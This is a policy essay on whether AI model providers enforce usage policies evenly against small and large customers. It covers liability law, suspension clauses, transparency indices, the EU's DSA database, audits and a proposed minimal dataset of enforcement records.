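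California's law on companion chatbots, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide. If operators know a user is a minor, they must suggest a break at least every three hours and take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit images. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Since November 2025, New York has required a similar procedure and regular reminders that the companion isn't human.

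Both laws place the duty on the company that offers the chatbot to users, not on a company that only supplies the model. A tutoring chatbot that sticks to chemistry probably isn't a companion, but one that chats with lonely students about their day might be. Anthropic's terms require customers to obey applicable laws and allow Anthropic to suspend those that don't, so a startup that broke the California law could lose access to its model in addition to losing a lawsuit.

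Courts have said little about whether the supplier is liable too. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued Google and the companion chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let her pursue Google on the theory that it had supplied a component of a defective product. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided the question. Google had unusually close ties to Character.AI, whose founders had worked at Google and later returned. A provider that had only sold API access to a startup would have a stronger defense.

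EU countries must apply a new product liability directive to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product and lets an injured person claim against the maker of a defective component. Courts haven't yet decided how this applies to a model that a startup uses through an API. A contract can't remove this liability to the injured person, but the companies can largely agree between themselves who ultimately pays. If courts apply the directive to model providers, the expected cost of keeping a dangerous customer will depend less on press coverage.

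### A suspension clause in plain words

A provider could replace a suspension clause like Anthropic's with this:

1. If your product is putting people in serious danger, we may suspend it at once. If stopping one user or feature is enough, we will stop only that.
2. If you break another safety rule, we will name the rule, show you the evidence and give you 3 to 14 days to fix the problem, depending on the danger. We may extend this once, and we will record why.
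3. If you report a safety problem promptly and fix it on time, we will not suspend you for it unless people are still in serious danger.
4. If you break a rule that protects our business, we will give you 60 days' notice. We may block the disputed activity in the meantime, but we will not call it a safety breach unless it is one.
5. If you appeal, someone who did not make the decision will answer within one business day.
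6. These terms apply whatever you pay us, and they continue if someone buys your company.

Under this clause, the provider could still act within minutes to stop the tutor from giving dangerous dieting advice, while the chemistry lessons continued. It could also stop a customer from copying its model and leave the rest of the customer's product running. The provider could no longer suspend a customer for becoming expensive, and would instead have to end the contract with notice.

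The tutoring company has no power to demand such a clause, and a very large customer might demand a weaker one. The sixth point therefore also has to bind the provider's sales staff, so that no custom contract can relax the first two points.

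## Who can check that the rules are applied evenly?

A provider can promise in its contracts to treat all customers alike, but a customer can't see whether it keeps the promise. The founder of the tutoring company knows how long she got to fix a filter, but not whether a company that pays a thousand times as much got longer. Providers may also change the rules in private contracts, as Klyman noted, so outsiders can't always tell which rules a large customer has to follow.

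### Keeping enforcement apart from sales

The cheapest check is for the provider to hide what customers pay from the staff who decide on suspensions, and not to tie those employees' bonuses to revenue. American rules for credit-rating agencies are similar. The company that issues a bond usually pays the agency that rates it, so people who sell the agency's services may not help decide its ratings.

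This separation is easy to weaken. A reviewer can often guess a customer's size from its traffic, and both departments answer to the same chief executive. OpenAI's governance has a comparable problem. Its nonprofit foundation is supposed to hold the company to its mission, but nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to the campaign site *OpenAI Report Card*.

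Outsiders also have trouble checking whether the separation exists. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on what they disclose. Only AI21 Labs, IBM and Writer published an organization chart for the teams behind their main model.

### What providers publish about enforcement

The Index has 100 yes-or-no questions. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, though the researchers also changed many of the questions and made some stricter. Five questions cover usage policies: who may use the model, what they may use it for, how the developer enforces the policy, how often it does so, and whether the policy differs by region.

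| Developer | Score on usage policy |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 100% |
| AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Writer | 80% |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI | 60% |
| Meta | 40% |
| Average | 69% |

The average is misleadingly high because all 13 developers got the two points for stating who may use the model and for what. On the other three questions, they earned 19 of 39 possible points, and Meta earned none.

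OpenAI has become less transparent about enforcement. In 2024 it described how reviewers and classifiers looked for misuse, and how repeated violations could lead to a warning, a temporary suspension or a ban. Wan and colleagues found much less detail in the document for its 2025 model o3, which said that the model could refuse to generate an image if a prompt might break the policy. OpenAI may have been enforcing its rules just as strictly, but outsiders had less information with which to check.

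Even a perfect score doesn't mean a provider is fair. Anthropic got all five points although its published totals don't separate startups from individuals. Anthropic reported that in the first half of 2026 it received 398,000 appeals against bans and reversed 42,000 of the bans. That is slightly more than one in ten, compared with one in 30 in the previous six months. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or it may have become more willing to correct them. If it broke these figures down by customer size and by rule, readers could at least see whether large companies win their appeals more often.

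Providers would still be reporting on their own enforcement, and only if they chose to. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the share of developers that agreed to prepare a report for the Index fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

### Europe's database of moderation decisions

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), an online platform that removes a post or suspends an account must explain why in a "statement of reasons" and send a copy to a public database without undue delay. The European Commission opened the database in September 2023 for the largest platforms, and smaller ones joined in February 2024. *Automated Transparency* (2024) points out that platforms had previously published totals covering six months or more, which revealed little about any single decision.

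Each record shows the type of content, what the platform did about it, and whether a person or software made the decision (*Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU*, 2023). It also shows whether the content was illegal or only against the platform's own rules.

In *The DSA Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023) analyzed all 353 million records that the eight largest social networks submitted in the first 100 days. They found large differences in the networks' speed, sanctions and use of automation. They also found that many records were inconsistent, X's most of all, and that the form didn't fully suit what platforms needed to report.

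Some of the errors are basic. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) found that X described some automated moderation in its own transparency reports but listed none in the DSA Transparency Database, and that Facebook and Instagram reported extensive fully automated moderation in one and none in the other. *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (2025) found duplicate records, probably caused by the database itself, and records from TikTok, Facebook, Snapchat and LinkedIn in which the platform acted before the content was published. Earlier research summarized in *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) found that platforms meet the formal requirements but leave out many informative optional details.

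A more serious gap for anyone looking for favoritism is that the database contains only the cases in which a platform acted, and it excludes personal data. A researcher therefore can't see that a platform left a celebrity's post up after removing an identical post by an unknown user.

It also contains little about AI startups. Anthropic's separate DSA report covers only some features of its Claude.ai chatbot, so it would not include a suspended API customer.

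### Audits and undercover tests

An outside auditor could draw 200 enforcement cases at random, read the evidence without knowing who the customer was, and decide what sanction the policy called for. Comparing those decisions with the provider's would show whether the provider had been more lenient with some customers. Two auditors should judge each case separately. In the Transparency Index, pairs of researchers agreed on 89% of 1,300 scores, though deciding on a suspension takes more judgment than answering yes-or-no questions about disclosure.

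*Record Sufficiency* (2026) applied ten questions about what a decision record should contain to 25 real statements from the EU database, one per platform. A language model graded the statements and the author checked the grades. The author saw only the database's copies, not the statements that users received, so the exercise tested how well platforms documented their decisions. An auditor would need the provider's evidence to judge whether a decision was right.

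The DSA requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. Applying the same rule to model providers would bring back the problem of auditors who depend on the companies they judge. A regulator could reduce this risk by choosing the auditor and setting the fee.

Undercover tests don't need the provider's cooperation. A consumer group could repeat PIRG's toy-company sign-up every six months with the same application and see whether the questions improve. It could also run two small products with the same missing filter, one on free credits and one at full price, and see which gets a warning first. But testers can't pose as a customer that spends $100 million a year. They also have to break the rules to test enforcement, so a provider could be within its rights to ban them. Klyman cites research on seven major developers that found none with a comprehensive exemption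 for researchers.

### Naming the model and recording the harm

Parents can't complain to a model's provider about a toy that talks to their child about sex if they don't know which provider it is. In January 2026, more than 100 organizations and individuals wrote to six makers of AI toys, including Mattel and FoloToy, to complain that the companies were not open enough about which models they used and how they had tested their products (Fairplay's *100+ Experts and Organizations Urge Transparency from AI Toy Companies* (2026)).

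Many business software companies already publish lists of the outside firms that process their customers' data, largely because of European privacy law. These lists often name a model provider. A toymaker could similarly print the name of its model provider on the box.

The label might be wrong. If OpenAI's account is correct, FoloToy's menu of models was inaccurate. A provider could let the public look up whether a product has approved access, but the provider may not know about products that reach its model through a cloud company or a contractor.

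Incident databases collect reports of harm, mostly from the press. Documented AI incidents rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), as cited by the privacy company Secure Privacy. The rise could reflect more harm, more use of AI or more reporting. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that studies responsible AI, reviewed how 13 providers report incidents and policy violations. It rated the leaders' reporting "moderate" and the rest "limited". According to Smith's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026), the review concluded that nobody knows how common harms and serious incidents are.

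Incident reports could be used to check enforcement only if they named the provider and recorded when it learned of the problem and what it did. Even then, the incident database would contain mostly cases that journalists found interesting.

### Sharing bans between providers

A customer that one provider bans can apply to another the same day. Providers could make this harder by telling each other whom they have banned and why. They already rely on shared databases to detect known child abuse images. In the first half of 2026, matches with such databases led to 12,614 of the 15,079 reports that Anthropic sent to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children.

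A shared list of banned companies is harder to get right than a shared list of abuse images, because an abuse image stays illegal whoever uploads it, while a company can fix its product or may have done nothing wrong. Suppose providers share 1,000 company bans a year and 2% are mistakes. Sharing means those 20 innocent companies could each lose every supplier instead of just one. The tutoring company could survive a move to another model, but not a ban by every provider.

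Providers could avoid much of this danger by limiting the shared list to a few kinds of grave breach, such as sexual content involving children, and adding a company only after someone who didn't make the original decision has reviewed it. If those reviewers caught three-quarters of the mistakes, five innocent companies would remain on the list instead of 20. Each entry should include the evidence, so that other providers can judge it themselves, and corrections should reach every provider within a day.

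Commercial breaches should stay off the list because a provider could otherwise use it to damage a rival. Competitors that agree not to serve someone risk violating American antitrust law, which is another reason for each provider to decide alone.

### Access for regulators

A regulator can demand records that a provider would not volunteer and compare several providers. The DSA also gives approved researchers a right to data from the largest platforms, but Trujillo and colleagues noted that researchers who tried to use it met widespread obstacles.

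For AI models, a regulator may have no clear rule to enforce. Klyman found that the EU AI Act requires providers to disclose their usage policies but not to enforce them. The voluntary commitments American companies made to the White House don't require enforcement either.

China requires providers to act against illegal use with warnings, limits or suspensions. But its guidance lists subverting state power among the risks that providers must guard against, so a regulator there could punish a provider for being too lenient with the government's critics. In the United States, the Defense Department was Anthropic's customer when it punished the company for keeping two safety rules. An agency that buys models shouldn't audit how providers enforce their policies.

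### Trade secrets

Some customers may fear closer monitoring more than unequal treatment. The tutoring company's most valuable assets are its hidden instructions and its knowledge of which hints help students. If its provider stores and reads more of the traffic to catch rule violations, the provider's product team could use that traffic to build a rival tutor. Klyman adds that close monitoring can lead to privacy breaches if the provider protects the data poorly.

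This is a strong argument against letting more people read customers' traffic, but an auditor can check for favoritism without reading much of it. They mainly need the rule, the severity of the breach and the dates, and can test the tutor by using it as a student would. If someone has to read conversations, the provider can limit access to its enforcement staff and record every time they open a file. Partnership on AI concluded that providers that host their own services can track how and why people use models without compromising privacy. But that finding is about general patterns of use, and investigating a single company is more intrusive.

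Providers also say they need secrecy to protect themselves. In the Transparency Index, Anthropic called information proprietary on 27 of the 100 questions, and Google said details of its computing could help others reverse-engineer its models. Secrecy is easier to defend for training methods than for enforcement records. A provider might reasonably hide how its filters work, since people could use the details to evade them. But a competitor would gain almost nothing from knowing that large customers got 12 days to fix a filter and small ones got five.

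### The smallest useful dataset

To show whether large customers get easier treatment, a provider would need one row for every case that a member of its staff opens. The row has to exist even if the provider takes no action, because inaction is one of the main forms leniency can take. Seven fields would be enough, all of them compulsory:

| Field | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Scrambled customer code | Finds repeat breaches without naming the customer |
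| Payments over the past year, in bands | Measures size |
| Rule and severity | Compares similar breaches |
| How the case began | Separates private discoveries from public complaints |
| Date opened | Starts the clock |
| Each action, with its date and any deadline | Shows warnings, extensions and suspensions |
| Date fixed or closed, and the result | Stops the clock |

Someone who can't see the customer's name or payments should grade the severity, and an outside auditor should regrade a tenth of the cases.

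The analysis should compare customers that broke the same kind of rule, equally badly and with similar records. Overall suspension rates can mislead, as these invented figures show:

| Customers | Suspended for minor breaches | Suspended for severe breaches | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 45% |
| Large, treated equally | 16 of 160 | 32 of 40 | 24% |
| Large, treated leniently | 8 of 160 | 20 of 40 | 14% |

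The large customers in the second row have a much lower overall suspension rate than the small ones, but only because they committed fewer severe breaches. In that row, the provider suspended 10% of customers with minor breaches and 80% of those with severe ones, whatever their size. The provider favored large customers only in the third row, where it suspended them less often than small ones at each level of severity.

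A provider may have a good reason to suspend large customers less often, since a suspension could cut off a million people who did nothing wrong. But those people are also exposed to the fault until the customer fixes it, so this reason doesn't justify giving a large customer a longer deadline. Deadlines and extensions are therefore better evidence of favoritism than suspensions. A comparison of how long cases last should include those still open, counted as lasting at least until today, because leaving them out would exclude the slowest repairs.

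Suppose a provider suspends 50% of small customers and 30% of large ones for similar breaches. Researchers would need about 95 cases in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance. If the rates were 50% and 40%, researchers would need about 390 in each group. Anthropic has thousands of large customers, so it may well have enough cases. For its five largest customers, an auditor would have to read the cases one by one.

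Researchers should analyze each provider separately. Trujillo and colleagues criticized an earlier study of the EU database for pooling the platforms, because TikTok supplied more than 60% of the records and dominated the result. Researchers should also separate safety rules from commercial ones, and breaches that became public from those that didn't, since the studies of auditors suggest that favoritism is most likely when the public can't see it.

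These records would still omit breaches that nobody at the provider looked into. To estimate how many there are, an auditor could pick 100 large and 100 small customers at random each year and test their products from the outside. If both groups had the same number of breaches but the provider had opened far fewer cases about large customers, it would be watching those customers less closely. The auditor could then check whether this was due to the large customers' privacy terms or to staff ignoring warnings.

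A provider could publish the results grouped by customer size and give the full records only to the auditor, since readers might recognize a very large customer even without its name. If the records also showed whether each customer received free credits and whether it competes with the provider, researchers could run the same comparison for subsidized startups and for rivals.
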